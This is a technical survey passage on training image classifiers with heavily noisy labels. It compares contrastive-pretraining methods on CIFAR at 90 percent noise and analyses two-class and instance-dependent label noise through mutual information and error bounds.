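Suppose the network groups 500 dog images together, and the CIFAR-10 labels have 90 percent inclusive noise. About 95 of the images are labeled "dog", and about 45 have each of the nine wrong labels. If the group is named after its most common label, all 500 images get the right name, including the 405 that were mislabeled. The counts vary by chance, but a wrong label would match or outnumber "dog" in only about one in ten thousand such groups.

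The vote needs a large group. Among 50 dogs, the expected counts are 9.5 for "dog" and 4.5 for each of the nine wrong labels, so at least one wrong label will often be as common as "dog" or more common.

It also needs a pure group. Suppose the network can't tell some cats from dogs and groups 300 dogs with 200 cats:

| Label | From the 300 dogs | From the 200 cats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 57 | 18 | 75 |
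| Cat | 27 | 38 | 65 |
| Each other class | 27 | 18 | 45 |

"Dog" usually wins, so all 200 cats get the wrong name. About one time in five, "cat" leads by chance, and the 300 dogs get the wrong name instead. With more labels per image, "dog" would win more reliably, but the cats would still get the wrong name.

On CIFAR-100 at 90 percent noise, a group of 500 images from a single class would have about 55 correct labels and only 4 or 5 of each wrong one, which makes the group easier to name than on CIFAR-10. But forming such groups is harder, because the features separate a hundred classes much less well than ten, so many groups contain a mix of classes.

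Real methods train a classifier on the features instead of counting votes group by group. The classifier can separate the cats from the dogs within a mixed group if their features differ at all. It still depends on a positive label margin and on features that separate the classes.

### Fixed features, noisy labels

*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Noisy Label Learning* (Zhang and Yao, 2020) splits training this way in a three-stage method called REED. Stage 1 trains a 50-layer network with SimCLR on the CIFAR images, without labels. Stage 2 freezes that network and trains a small classifier on its features with the noisy labels. Stage 3 uses the classifier to decide which labels to keep, correct or drop, then trains an 18-layer network with MixMatch, much as DivideMix does.

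Stopping after Stage 2 shows what noisy labels can do when they only have to divide up existing features. These are best accuracies, with DivideMix using one network at test time:

| Dataset and noise rate | Cross-entropy | DivideMix | REED without Stage 3 | Full REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 86.8 | 95.2 | 91.8 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 79.4 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 62.9 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
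| CIFAR-10, 90% | 42.7 | 75.5 | 89.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 62.0 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 46.7 | 72.8 | 64.1 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 19.9 | 58.3 | 60.2 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 10.1 | 29.9 | 54.8 | 59.6 |

As label noise on CIFAR-10 rises from 20 to 90 percent, ordinary training loses 44 points of accuracy, while the classifier on fixed SimCLR features loses less than 3. Fixed features limit accuracy at low noise. On CIFAR-100 at 20 percent noise, DivideMix is 10 points more accurate, because most of the labels are right and the network can learn better features from them than SimCLR does. At 90 percent noise, the network can no longer learn better features from the labels, and the classifier on fixed features is more accurate than DivideMix by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100.

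Some of that lead may come from the 50-layer network, since the cross-entropy and DivideMix scores come from 18-layer ones.

Zhang and Yao also trained a network on clean labels, froze either its features or its classifier, and retrained the other on noisy labels, at noise rates of up to 50 percent. With the features frozen, the classifier soon came close to the clean network's accuracy and stayed there. With the classifier frozen, the features deteriorated much as they do in ordinary training. Zhang and Yao concluded that noise damages features far more than it damages classifiers. But the frozen features had been learned from clean labels, so they already separated the classes. Stage 2 of REED is a fairer test because its features were learned without labels.

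### Good features do not prevent memorization

Ciortan, Dupuis and Peel (2021), in *A Framework using Contrastive Learning for Classification with Noisy Labels*, let the whole network keep learning after contrastive pretraining. They compared three losses at 80 percent symmetric noise, with an 18-layer network:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
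|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.0 | 27.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Early-learning regularization | 18.3 | 84.8 | 16.2 | 45.3 |
| A noise-robust loss | 42.8 | 59.9 | 20.1 | 50.2 |

Pretraining barely helped cross-entropy, because the network could still memorize the wrong labels and lose the good features as it did so. It helped early-learning regularization by 66 points on CIFAR-10. That method relies on the network's early predictions being right, and pretraining makes them right much more often. (The noise was probably exclusive, since ordinary training ended at 58, 35 and 17 percent accuracy at noise rates of 40, 60 and 80 percent. If so, this test is about as hard as 89 percent inclusive noise on CIFAR-10.)

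Huang and colleagues saw the same failure at 90 percent noise. When they kept the contrastive loss but trained the classifier directly on the noisy labels, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 20.6 percent, close to the 19 percent of labels that were correct.

Cross-entropy can still work if something limits memorization. Ciortan and colleagues got competitive results with it on CIFAR-100 by lowering the learning rate, which kept the network closer to its pretrained weights. In *Contrast to Divide*, Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2021) combined cross-entropy with MixUp. After SimCLR pretraining, their 34-layer network reached 87.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 55.5 percent on CIFAR-100 at 90 percent inclusive noise. MixUp without pretraining had scored 52.2 and 14.6 percent in Li and colleagues' tests with an 18-layer network.

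### Contrastive learning before or during training

Contrast to Divide, or C2D, runs SimCLR for 1,000 epochs on the CIFAR training images and then starts an existing method from the resulting weights. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues designed it to fix the warm-up in methods such as DivideMix. During the warm-up, the network trains on the noisy labels and has to both learn features and give wrong labels a higher loss than right ones. On CIFAR-100, one epoch of warm-up after SimCLR gave better features and separated the losses of right and wrong labels better than training from scratch did at any point.

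At 90 percent noise, C2D with DivideMix scored 93.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 58.7 percent on CIFAR-100, both with the usual 18-layer network. Pretraining followed by plain cross-entropy with MixUp scored only 3 points lower on CIFAR-100, so most of the gain over DivideMix alone came from the pretraining. A 50-layer network raised the CIFAR-100 score of C2D with DivideMix to 64.3 percent. At 95 percent noise on CIFAR-10, where the label margin is 5 points, C2D with DivideMix reached 89.2 percent.

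UNICON applies the contrastive loss during training instead of beforehand, and only to the images it treats as mislabeled. It also selects the same number of examples from every class to treat as clean. Karim and colleagues found that after warm-up at 90 percent noise, DivideMix selected 1,228 examples from one CIFAR-10 class and only 10 from another. The network can hardly produce good pseudo-labels for a class with so few examples. Like DivideMix's class-balance penalty, equal selection assumes classes of equal size.

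UNICON scored 90.8 percent on CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise and 50.6 percent at 98 percent noise. On CIFAR-100 at 90 percent noise, Karim and colleagues report a gain of 11.4 points over the best earlier method. If that method was ELR+, which scored 33.4 percent, UNICON reached about 45 percent, well below C2D.

Twin Contrastive Learning (TCL) also trains everything together, using one 18-layer network to produce both features and class predictions. It models each class as a round cluster in the feature space. If an image labeled "car" lies among the dogs, TCL gives that label less weight and relies more on the network's prediction for another altered copy of the image. At 90 percent noise, TCL scored 89.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 54.5 percent on CIFAR-100, averaged over the last five epochs.

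Huang and colleagues' ablations show how much the features help in finding wrong labels. In a simpler version of TCL, judging labels by their loss gave 16.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 90 percent noise, while judging them by feature clusters gave 45.9 percent. TCL also depends on a term that rewards confident predictions spread evenly over the classes. Without it, the full method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.4 to 34.5 percent.

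*Manifold DivideMix* (Fooladgar, To and colleagues, 2023) uses contrastive learning both before and during training. The method pretrains a single 18-layer network for 1,000 epochs, drops the images farthest from their neighbors in feature space, and then sorts and relabels the rest as in DivideMix. It blends the features of two images as well as the images themselves. It scored 93.7 percent on CIFAR-10 at 90 percent noise.

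The method is mainly meant to handle images that belong to none of the classes. In one test, Fooladgar and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the CIFAR-100 images with ImageNet images and randomized another 40 percent of the labels. Ordinary training reached 41.4 percent accuracy at its best epoch, pretraining without any treatment of the noise reached 47.5 percent, and the full method reached 63.1 percent. The treatment of the noise therefore contributed more than the pretraining in this test.

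| Method | When contrastive learning happens | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REED | Before | 93.6 | 59.6 |
| C2D with DivideMix | Before | 93.6 | 58.7 |
| UNICON | During | 90.8 | about 45 |
| TCL | During | 89.4 | 54.5 |
| Manifold DivideMix | Before and during | 93.7 | – |

Only Zheltonozhskii and colleagues say explicitly that a redrawn label may be the true one. The noise was almost certainly inclusive in the other four papers too, because exclusive noise at 90 percent leaves nothing to learn on CIFAR-10, and all four compare their methods with scores that match Li and colleagues' inclusive results. Small differences in the table mean little, because scores for the same method vary between papers. For example, Fooladgar and colleagues list UNICON at 88.1 percent instead of 90.8.

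### Networks pretrained on other data

C2D and the other methods in the table learn their features from the CIFAR training images alone. Newer methods can start from a network already trained on millions of other images, so it matters whether those images had labels or captions.

Combined with ProMix, XMix has some of the strongest recent scores at 90 percent noise, with 95.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 68.0 percent on CIFAR-100. It finds similar images with DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, so it could group images of dogs but could not label them as dogs. PLReMix, a 2025 method that uses no outside images, scored 50.2 percent on CIFAR-100, less than C2D had reached four years earlier with a network of the same size.

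CLIP, by contrast, learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. Without training on any CIFAR labels, it can give a probability for each class by comparing a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Learning with Noisy Labels Using Collaborative Sample Selection and Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning* (Miao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses these probabilities to check the noisy labels. The method treats a label as correct when CLIP's probability for it and the main classifier's loss, taken together, resemble those of a correct label.

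On CIFAR-100 at 90 percent noise, this method reached 68.5 percent accuracy, compared with 54.9 for PropMix, a related method that doesn't use CLIP. CLIP had already learned what many of the class names mean from its training text, so the method didn't have to rely only on the noisy labels to name the classes. The score is therefore weak evidence about learning from noisy labels alone.

Pretraining on human labels can even reduce accuracy. When Zheltonozhskii and colleagues started ELR+ from a network trained on ImageNet's clean labels, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 60.8 to 48.6 percent at 80 percent noise and from 33.4 to 23 percent at 90 percent. DivideMix started well from the same kind of network but failed soon after the warm-up, when right and wrong labels had almost the same losses. On Clothing1M, however, Zhang and Yao found that ImageNet pretraining raised DivideMix's accuracy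 from 69.7 to 74.8 percent.

### Features or tolerance of noise?

These results may reflect the quality of the features more than tolerance of noise. REED's classifier on fixed features scored 89.1 and 54.8 percent with 90 percent noise. Huang and colleagues' nearest-neighbor test, which also used features learned without labels but had clean labels for classification, scored 86.4 and 53.8 percent. The comparison is rough because the networks and classifiers differ, but the noisy labels seem to have reduced accuracy only slightly once the features had been learned.

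The amount of information in the labels supports the same conclusion. Matching ten names to ten perfect groups means choosing one of about 3.6 million arrangements, which takes about 22 bits. At 90 percent inclusive noise, each CIFAR-10 label carries only about 0.05 bits about the true class, but all 50,000 together carry about 2,600 bits. Even at 98 percent noise, the most common label among the 5,000 dog images would be wrong only about 1 percent of the time. UNICON's 50.6 percent accuracy at that noise rate therefore reflects the difficulty of forming the groups and using the labels well, rather than a lack of information for naming the groups.

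A control experiment by Zheltonozhskii and colleagues complicates this view. They trained MixMatch on only correct CIFAR-100 labels, about as many as remain correct under 90 percent noise. It scored 64.6 percent from scratch and 66.1 percent after SimCLR pretraining. Pretraining therefore added only 1.5 points with clean labels, compared with the 27 points it added to DivideMix with noisy labels. So the features were useful mainly because they helped the method tell right labels from wrong ones. C2D does tolerate noise, since its best score of 64.3 percent is within 2 points of MixMatch with the same pretraining and only correct labels, but this tolerance comes largely from the features.

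The noisy labels are still necessary, because someone could sort the same photographs by animal, background or viewpoint, and features alone don't determine which sorting is wanted. If the labels have zero margin, the groups would be named at random even if the photographs were grouped perfectly.

An experimenter could separate the two contributions by freezing one set of label-free features and training the same classifier on them, first with clean labels and then at each noise rate. The clean-label score would show how much accuracy the features allow, and the drop from it would show how much the noise takes away. Huang and colleagues' appendix reports a similar comparison. At 90 percent noise on CIFAR-100, TCL's classifier scored 54.5 percent, while a nearest-neighbor test with clean labels on TCL's features scored 64.1. On CIFAR-10 the two scores were 89.4 and 90.6. However, the noisy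 labels had helped to shape those features, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two contributions. For a method that uses CLIP, the matching control is CLIP's accuracy with no CIFAR labels.

A harder test would keep the features and the noise rate fixed but change the task. SimCLR randomly recolours the copies it makes of each image, which teaches the network to ignore colour. If the classes were "mostly blue", "mostly green" and so on, the labels could have the same margin as before, but the features would group the images by properties other than colour, so most groups would contain images from several classes.

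## What changes when there are only two classes

In a yes-or-no task, every error goes to the same wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, "dog" can be the most common label for pictures of dogs with only 19 percent of the labels, because the other 81 percent are split evenly among nine wrong classes, at 9 percent each. With two classes, the correct label is the most common only if it makes up more than half of the labels.

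"90 percent noise" means something different for a supervisor that answers yes or no. Under the inclusive convention, the experimenter redraws 90 percent of the labels by coin flip, and half of the redraws land on the true answer, so the flip rate is 45 percent and the supervisor is right 55 percent of the time. A two-class labeler that is wrong much more than half the time is still informative. At a literal flip rate of 90 percent, swapping every yes and no gives labels that are 90 percent accurate, and ten questions with known answers would almost certainly show that the swap is needed.

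### The same lead, more chance variation

At 90 percent inclusive noise, the label margin is 10 points with either two or ten classes, but a vote is less reliable with two. Among 500 images from one CIFAR-10 class, the true label appears about 95 times and each other label about 45 times. With two classes, the expected counts are 275 and 225, so the lead is 50 in both cases.

With two classes, every label in a group of 500 counts for either the true class or its rival, and the true class's lead has a standard deviation of about 22. With ten classes, about 360 of the 500 labels are for neither the true class nor the rival being compared, so they don't affect the lead, and its standard deviation is only about 12. A wrong label ties or wins in about one group in 70 with two classes, compared with one in 10,000 with ten.

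### Information per label

Mutual information measures how much a noisy label reveals about the true class. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If $Y$ is the true class and $\tilde Y$ the noisy label, the mutual information is

$$I(Y;\tilde Y) = \sum_{y,\tilde y} \Pr(y,\tilde y)\,\log_2 \frac{\Pr(y,\tilde y)}{\Pr(y)\,\Pr(\tilde y)}.$$

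The sum covers every combination of true class and label. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if labels were independent of classes.

Suppose there are $K$ equally common classes, a label is right with probability $p$, and each wrong label has probability $q$. Every class and every label then has probability $1/K$. Each matching combination has probability $p/K$ and each mismatched one $q/K$, so the sum becomes

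$$I = p\,\log_2(Kp) + (K-1)\,q\,\log_2(Kq).$$

At 90 percent inclusive noise, $Kq$ is 0.9 for any number of classes, so each wrong label is 0.9 times as common as it would be by chance. The true label is 1.1 times as common as by chance with two classes, 1.9 times with ten and 10.9 times with a hundred. This gives

$$\begin{aligned}
K=2:&\quad 0.55\log_2 1.1 + 0.45\log_2 0.9 = 0.0756 - 0.0684 = 0.0072\\
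K=10:&\quad 0.19\log_2 1.9 + 0.81\log_2 0.9 = 0.1759 - 0.1231 = 0.0528\\
K=100:&\quad 0.109\log_2 10.9 + 0.891\log_2 0.9 = 0.3756 - 0.1354 = 0.2402
\end{aligned}$$

A yes-or-no labeler with accuracy $a$ and random errors provides $1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ bits per label. Setting this equal to the CIFAR figures and solving for $a$ gives the accuracy at which a two-class labeler's labels are as informative as the CIFAR labels.

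| | Two classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 55% | 19% | 10.9% |
| Label margin | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Information per label | 0.007 bits | 0.053 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Equally informative yes-or-no labeler | 55% accurate | 63% accurate | 78% accurate |
| Information needed to identify the class | 1 bit | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Share of it in one label | 0.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |

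(With exclusive noise, the CIFAR-100 margin is 9.1 points, each label has 0.21 bits, and the equivalent accuracy is 76 percent.)

By this measure, the labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment are about seven times as informative as those of a supervisor with 55 percent accuracy, and the CIFAR-100 labels are about 33 times as informative. A supervisor with 63 or 78 percent accuracy performs well above chance.

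The comparison probably exaggerates the image benchmarks' advantage. The margin is the same in all three cases, and choosing among a hundred classes takes more information than choosing between two. As a share of the information needed to choose the class, a CIFAR-10 label provides about twice as much as the two-class label, and a CIFAR-100 label five times as much.

Mutual information also gives the same score, 0.53 bits, to a labeler that is wrong 90 percent of the time and one that is right 90 percent of the time. And it can rank classifiers in the wrong order. *L_DMI* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with unequal flip rates, in which one classifier's answers have 8 percent more information about the true classes than another's but slightly less about the noisy labels.

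A labeler's accuracy also doesn't determine how informative its labels are. Suppose a labeler of cat and dog photographs gets every dog right but calls 90 percent of the cats dogs. If the two animals are equally common, it is right 55 percent of the time, the same as a labeler that mislabels 45 percent of each animal. But its labels are more informative, because every photograph it labels "cat" shows a cat. Each label provides 0.052 bits of information about the true class, about as much as a CIFAR-10 label at 90 percent noise.

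### Selection turns into relabeling

On CIFAR-10, rejecting the label "car" leaves nine other classes to choose from. If the network gives "car" a probability of 30 percent, the remaining 70 percent may be so spread out across the other classes that "car" is still its best guess. In a yes-or-no task, a network that gives "yes" 30 percent must give "no" 70 percent, so a high loss identifies both a suspect label and its replacement.

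With two classes, the loss is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, when the network gives the example's label more than 50 percent probability. Small-loss selection with this threshold therefore keeps the examples whose labels match the network's predictions. Relabeling keeps the same examples and flips the labels on the rest. This makes Co-teaching and DivideMix much more alike, and the main remaining difference is whether the rejected images return to training with the opposite label.

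*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives conditions under which this threshold works perfectly. It analyses a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial examples that each combine a class-dependent signal with random noise. If the flip rates are constants below one half, then at some point in training every correctly labeled example has a loss of at most $\log 2$ and every mislabeled one has a loss of at least $\log 2$. With more training, the network memorizes some of the wrong labels. The theorem requires inputs with far more dimensions than there are examples, and it doesn't state how the amount of data must grow as the flip rate approaches one half.

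With real data, correctly labeled and mislabeled examples would be hard to separate at a 45 percent flip rate. A network that had learned the classes without memorizing any labels would assign the true class a probability of 55 percent. Its loss would be 0.60 on a correctly labeled example and 0.80 on a mislabeled one, a gap of 0.2. At 90 percent inclusive noise, the corresponding gap would be 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100.

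Mistakes about a whole group of examples are also harder to undo. Suppose a network must decide whether a photograph shows an animal, and 50 of the training photographs show frogs. At a 45 percent flip rate, more frogs will be labeled "no" than "yes" about one time in five, by chance. If the network learns "no" for frogs, selection keeps the wrong labels and rejects the right ones, and relabeling then changes the right ones to "no", so labels that were about half right become entirely wrong.

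A network can make the same kind of mistake on CIFAR-10, for example by classifying dogs as cats. But only 9 percent of the dogs are labeled "cat", while 19 percent are labeled "dog", so the labels are fairly strong evidence against the mistake. With two classes, typically 45 percent of the labels would match the mistaken class and 55 percent would match the correct one.

In DivideMix, only the noisy labels help distinguish a network that has the classes the right way round from one that swaps every yes and no. The swapped network would be just as confident and just as consistent across altered copies of an image, and with balanced classes it would have the same class-balance penalty. On 1,000 held-out noisy labels, it would score about 45 percent instead of 55, which is easy to detect. For a group of 50, the sampling error is about 7 points, so a reversal could easily go unnoticed.

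Xu and colleagues' loss function has this ambiguity. It tabulates how often each prediction occurs with each noisy label and takes the negative logarithm of the absolute value of the table's determinant. Reversing every prediction swaps the table's two rows, which changes only the determinant's sign, so a perfect classifier and its exact opposite have the same loss. Xu and colleagues first train with ordinary cross-entropy, which would normally favor the correct classifier over its opposite as long as most labels in each class are correct.

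### Pair flipping at 45 percent

The pair-flipping experiment in the co-teaching paper is the closest well-known match to a two-class test at a 45 percent flip rate. Each CIFAR-10 image in it has a 55 percent chance of keeping its true label and a 45 percent chance of getting the label of the next class in the list. Priebe and colleagues, who also trained networks with this kind of noise, say that it effectively reduces the ten-class problem to a binary one. They report that networks could learn on MNIST and CIFAR-10 right up to the 50 percent limit. Han and colleagues point out that beyond this limit, no method can learn the true classes without further assumptions.

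Co-teaching's 72.6 percent is encouraging because picking at random between the two possible labels would score 50 percent, but pair-flipping labels reveal far more than those in a real yes-or-no task. Dogs are labeled "dog" 55 percent of the time and "frog" 45 percent, while frogs are labeled "frog" or "horse" in the same proportions. Because no frog is labeled "dog", a network can easily learn from the labels how dogs differ from frogs. It needs the 10-point gap only to decide which of its two labels each group should have. In a yes-or-no task, both classes have the same two labels, so the network also has to use that gap to learn the features that distinguish the classes.

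Identifying the class of a CIFAR-10 image takes 3.3 bits of information. A pair-flipped label provides 2.3 of those bits because it rules out eight of the ten classes. With only two classes, identifying the class takes 1 bit, and a label with the same flip rate provides 0.007 bits.

Later work has kept to similar limits. *Drainage* (2025) tests class-conditional noise on both CIFAR datasets at up to 45 percent. On CIFAR-100, each corrupted label becomes the next class in a group of five related classes, so each image again has two possible labels out of a hundred.

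### Experiments with real yes-or-no tasks

Few published experiments test two-class learning with random flip rates of 40 percent or more, and most of those use small datasets or small models. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to correct any loss function for known flip rates. Write the two answers as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\rho_{+}$ and $\rho_{-}$ be the flip rates of examples whose true answers are $+1$ and $-1$. For a prediction $t$ and a given label $y$, the corrected loss is

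$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+}-\rho_{-}}.$$

When both flip rates are 45 percent, the corrected loss is 5.5 times the loss on the given label minus 4.5 times the loss on the opposite one. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on the true label. But a single wrong label has a much larger effect, so the average over the training examples is stable only with a lot of data.

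The method works if the two flip rates add up to less than 1, even when one of them is above one half. The labeler that labels 90 percent of cats as dogs meets this condition. A classifier trained the ordinary way would always answer "dog", because most cats have that label. Natarajan and colleagues' second method weights the two kinds of mistake differently, which is equivalent to moving the cutoff. In this example, the classifier should answer "cat" whenever it estimates more than a 5 percent chance that the label is "cat".

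They tested both methods with classical classifiers instead of deep networks. At a 40 percent flip rate, accuracy was 98.5 percent on artificial points that a straight line can separate, and 88.5 percent on a harder two-dimensional dataset where clean labels gave 90.8. Real data gave much weaker results. These are the scores for the corrected loss on six standard datasets, beside the share of examples in the larger class:

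| Dataset | Examples | Larger class | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 263 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 67.8 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 65.1 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Thyroid | 215 | 69.8 | 87.8 | 83.1 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 67.2 |
| Heart | 270 | 55.6 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Image | 2,086 | 57.0 | 82.5 | 63.5 |

With 40 percent of labels flipped, four of the six scores are within three points of what a classifier would get by always giving the more common answer. Natarajan and colleagues' two methods scored the same as each other on both the breast cancer and diabetes data, which suggests that both were nearly always giving that answer. Learning can also fail abruptly, as on the heart data, where accuracy fell from 83 to 57 percent when the flip rate doubled.

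*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) moved to neural networks, though with only two layers, and to a loss that doesn't need the flip rates. For each example, the method takes the usual loss and subtracts the loss on a mismatched pair, which combines the input of one randomly chosen example with the label of another. If a network always gives the majority answer, the two terms cancel on average, so it gets no advantage from ignoring the input. On average, label noise only multiplies this loss by $1-\rho_{+}-\rho_{-}$, which leaves the best classifier unchanged.

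With balanced classes and 40 percent of the labels in each class flipped, peer loss raised accuracy from 88.3 to 97.3 percent on Twonorm, an artificial dataset of 7,400 points. On Splice, which has about 3,200 DNA sequences, accuracy rose from 62.6 to 81.9 percent. Accuracy rose less on the German credit data, from 55.6 to 60.6 percent, and on the image data, from 73.2 to 74.1 percent. Two-class learning at a 40 percent flip rate is therefore possible on real data, but the results depend heavily on the dataset. Raising the flip rate from 40 to 45 percent would halve the multiplier from 0.2 to 0.1, and the paper's error bound would require four times as many examples for the same guarantee.

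Xu and colleagues tested two-class image tasks. In one, they merged the classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, into bags and clothes, and trained another two-layer network. They redrew a fraction $r$ of the labels at random from both classes, which flips about $r/2$ of them. Ordinary cross-entropy did about as well as their own loss while most labels in each class were right, but the task was easy, and always answering "clothes" would have scored 90 percent. They also trained a 16-layer network on 12,500 photographs of cats and dogs, but changed labels only from cat to dog. At the same overall accuracy, one-way flips leave much more information about the true labels than flipping both classes equally, so this experiment didn't test a near-random labeler.

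Recent work with deep networks mostly uses lower flip rates. For its main test on real images, *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* trained a standard convolutional network to distinguish airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 20 percent of the labels flipped. The network's predictions at first disagreed with the wrong labels, but it later memorized all of them, as the theory predicts. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists its two yes-or-no datasets, on credit card fraud and poisonous mushrooms, only at 20 percent symmetric noise. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's cat-and-dog experiment, only a fifth of the labels were random. At a 20 percent flip rate, each label on a balanced task provides 0.28 bits of information, about 38 times as much as at 45 percent.

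## Errors that depend on the image

These two-class experiments flipped labels regardless of the input. Real labelers get some inputs wrong far more often than others; a labeler judging arguments, for example, may struggle with subtle flaws. When errors depend on the input, which is called instance-dependent noise, a student can learn the right answers from one pattern of errors and fail completely on another with the same error rate.

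### Two labelers with the same accuracy

Suppose two labelers sort photographs into cats and dogs, and each is right 60 percent of the time. The random labeler has a 40 percent chance of error each time it labels a photograph, even one it has seen before. The consistent labeler is always right about daylight photographs, which make up 60 percent of the collection, and always wrong about dark ones. If cats and dogs are equally common in both kinds of light, the two labelers have the same noise transition matrix and their labels have the same mutual information with the true classes, so neither measure distinguishes them.

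Asking for repeated labels of the same photograph reveals the difference between the two labelers. With 101 labels per photograph from the random labeler, a majority vote is right about 98 percent of the time. The consistent labeler gives the same answer all 101 times, so the vote is still right only 60 percent of the time. Adding new photographs doesn't correct its errors either, because it also labels every new dark dog "cat".

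### Why selection keeps consistent errors

Small-loss selection works when wrong labels are harder to learn than right ones. But if dark dogs are labeled as cats, the errors follow a simple pattern that many examples share, so a network can learn it as early as any other.

A less extreme labeler might call 70 percent of dark dogs cats. A network that has learned this pattern without memorizing individual labels gives a dark dog a 70 percent probability of being a cat. Its loss is 0.36 on the wrong label and 1.20 on the right one, so selection and relabeling both reinforce the mistake, as in the frog example.

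Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, measured something similar on CIFAR-100N, a set of human labels for CIFAR-100 in which 40 percent are wrong. On the images whose labels scored as most likely to be clean, the network's pseudo-labels matched 99.7 percent of the given labels but were right only 74.7 percent of the time, so about a quarter of the supposedly clean labels were wrong. Fan and Li's remedy, TRACE, judges the given label and the pseudo-label separately. Adding it to DivideMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-100N only from 55.2 to 56.0 percent.

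The loss also becomes misleading sooner. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network on noisy CIFAR-100 labels for between one and eight epochs, then used each image's loss to judge its label in a second stage of training. Under 60 percent symmetric noise, lengthening the first stage from one epoch to eight lowered the final accuracy from 80.2 to 76.3 percent. Under 40 percent instance-dependent noise, it fell from 78.2 to 68.8 percent. When they instead counted the epochs in which the network's prediction had disagreed with the label, accuracy under instance-dependent noise fell only from 82.7 to 81.5 percent.

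### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give a measure that does distinguish the two labelers. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the true answer for image $x$ is "yes", and $\tilde\eta(x)$ the probability that its noisy label is "yes". The relative signal strength of the image is

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \max\left(\frac{\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12}{\eta(x) - \tfrac12},\; 0\right).$$

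The signal strength is zero when the more likely noisy label is wrong. With more than two classes, the formula divides the top class's lead over each other class in the noisy labels by the same lead in the true labels, and takes the smallest ratio. If an image has a definite true class, the signal strength is the label margin for that image, or zero if the margin is negative.

The random labeler has a 60 percent chance of labeling any photograph of a dog "dog", so the strength is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 for every photograph. With the consistent labeler, the strength is 1 for photographs taken in daylight and 0 for those taken in the dark.

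Zhu and colleagues used this measure to bound the excess error, which is how many more mistakes a student makes than the best possible classifier. Choose a level of signal strength $\kappa$, and let at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the images be at or below it. With $K$ classes and $n$ noisy labels, every training method faces some problem of this kind on which its expected excess error is at least

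$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}\right).$$

The $\Omega$ marks a term at least proportional to the expression in brackets. That term shrinks as the number of labels grows, but the term with $\varepsilon$ doesn't.

The simplest method nearly matches this bound. Noise-ignorant training picks whichever rule agrees with the most noisy labels, as if they were all correct. Its expected excess error is at most

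$$\varepsilon + \tilde{\mathcal{O}}\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right),$$

where $V$ measures how flexible the student's set of possible rules is, and $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}$ leaves out constants and logarithms.

For the random labeler, $\kappa$ can be just under 0.2 with $\varepsilon$ at zero. The error still shrinks towards zero as labels are added, but the factor $1/\kappa$ makes the data term about five times as large as with clean labels, so the same guarantee takes about 25 times as many labels. In a small simulation by Zhu and colleagues, a linear classifier trained on 400 points from two overlapping clouds averaged 92.1 percent accuracy with clean labels and 89.2 percent with 40 percent of the labels flipped at random.

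For the consistent labeler, $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 however many labels there are, so the lower bound on excess error is 20 points and the upper bound is 40. A student that copies the labeler is wrong about every dark photograph and scores 60 percent. A student that ignored the labels on dark photographs and guessed at random would score 80 percent.

Error rates can vary between images without doing harm. Zhu and colleagues proved that when every image has a definite true class, noise leaves the best classifier unchanged if and only if the right label is the most likely one for each image. A labeler with a 5 percent chance of mislabeling each daylight photograph and a 45 percent chance of mislabeling each dark one meets this condition. With enough of its labels, a student could learn to classify both kinds.

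A labeler's average accuracy is weak evidence of whether the condition holds. Suppose a labeler always labels 22 percent of the photographs correctly and labels each of the rest correctly 49 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 60 percent. A student that learned the likelier label for every photograph would be correct on only 22 percent of them, because it would always be wrong on the photographs that the labeler gets wrong slightly more often than right. For a labeler that is 55 percent accurate, such photographs could make up almost 90 percent of the total.

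### When a student can do better

The lower bound describes the worst case. If a labeler marks dogs in dark photographs as cats, the labels alone can't reveal the error, because the data would be the same if those animals really were cats. A student's features may provide other evidence of the error, for example by placing dogs in dark photographs close to dogs in daylight ones.

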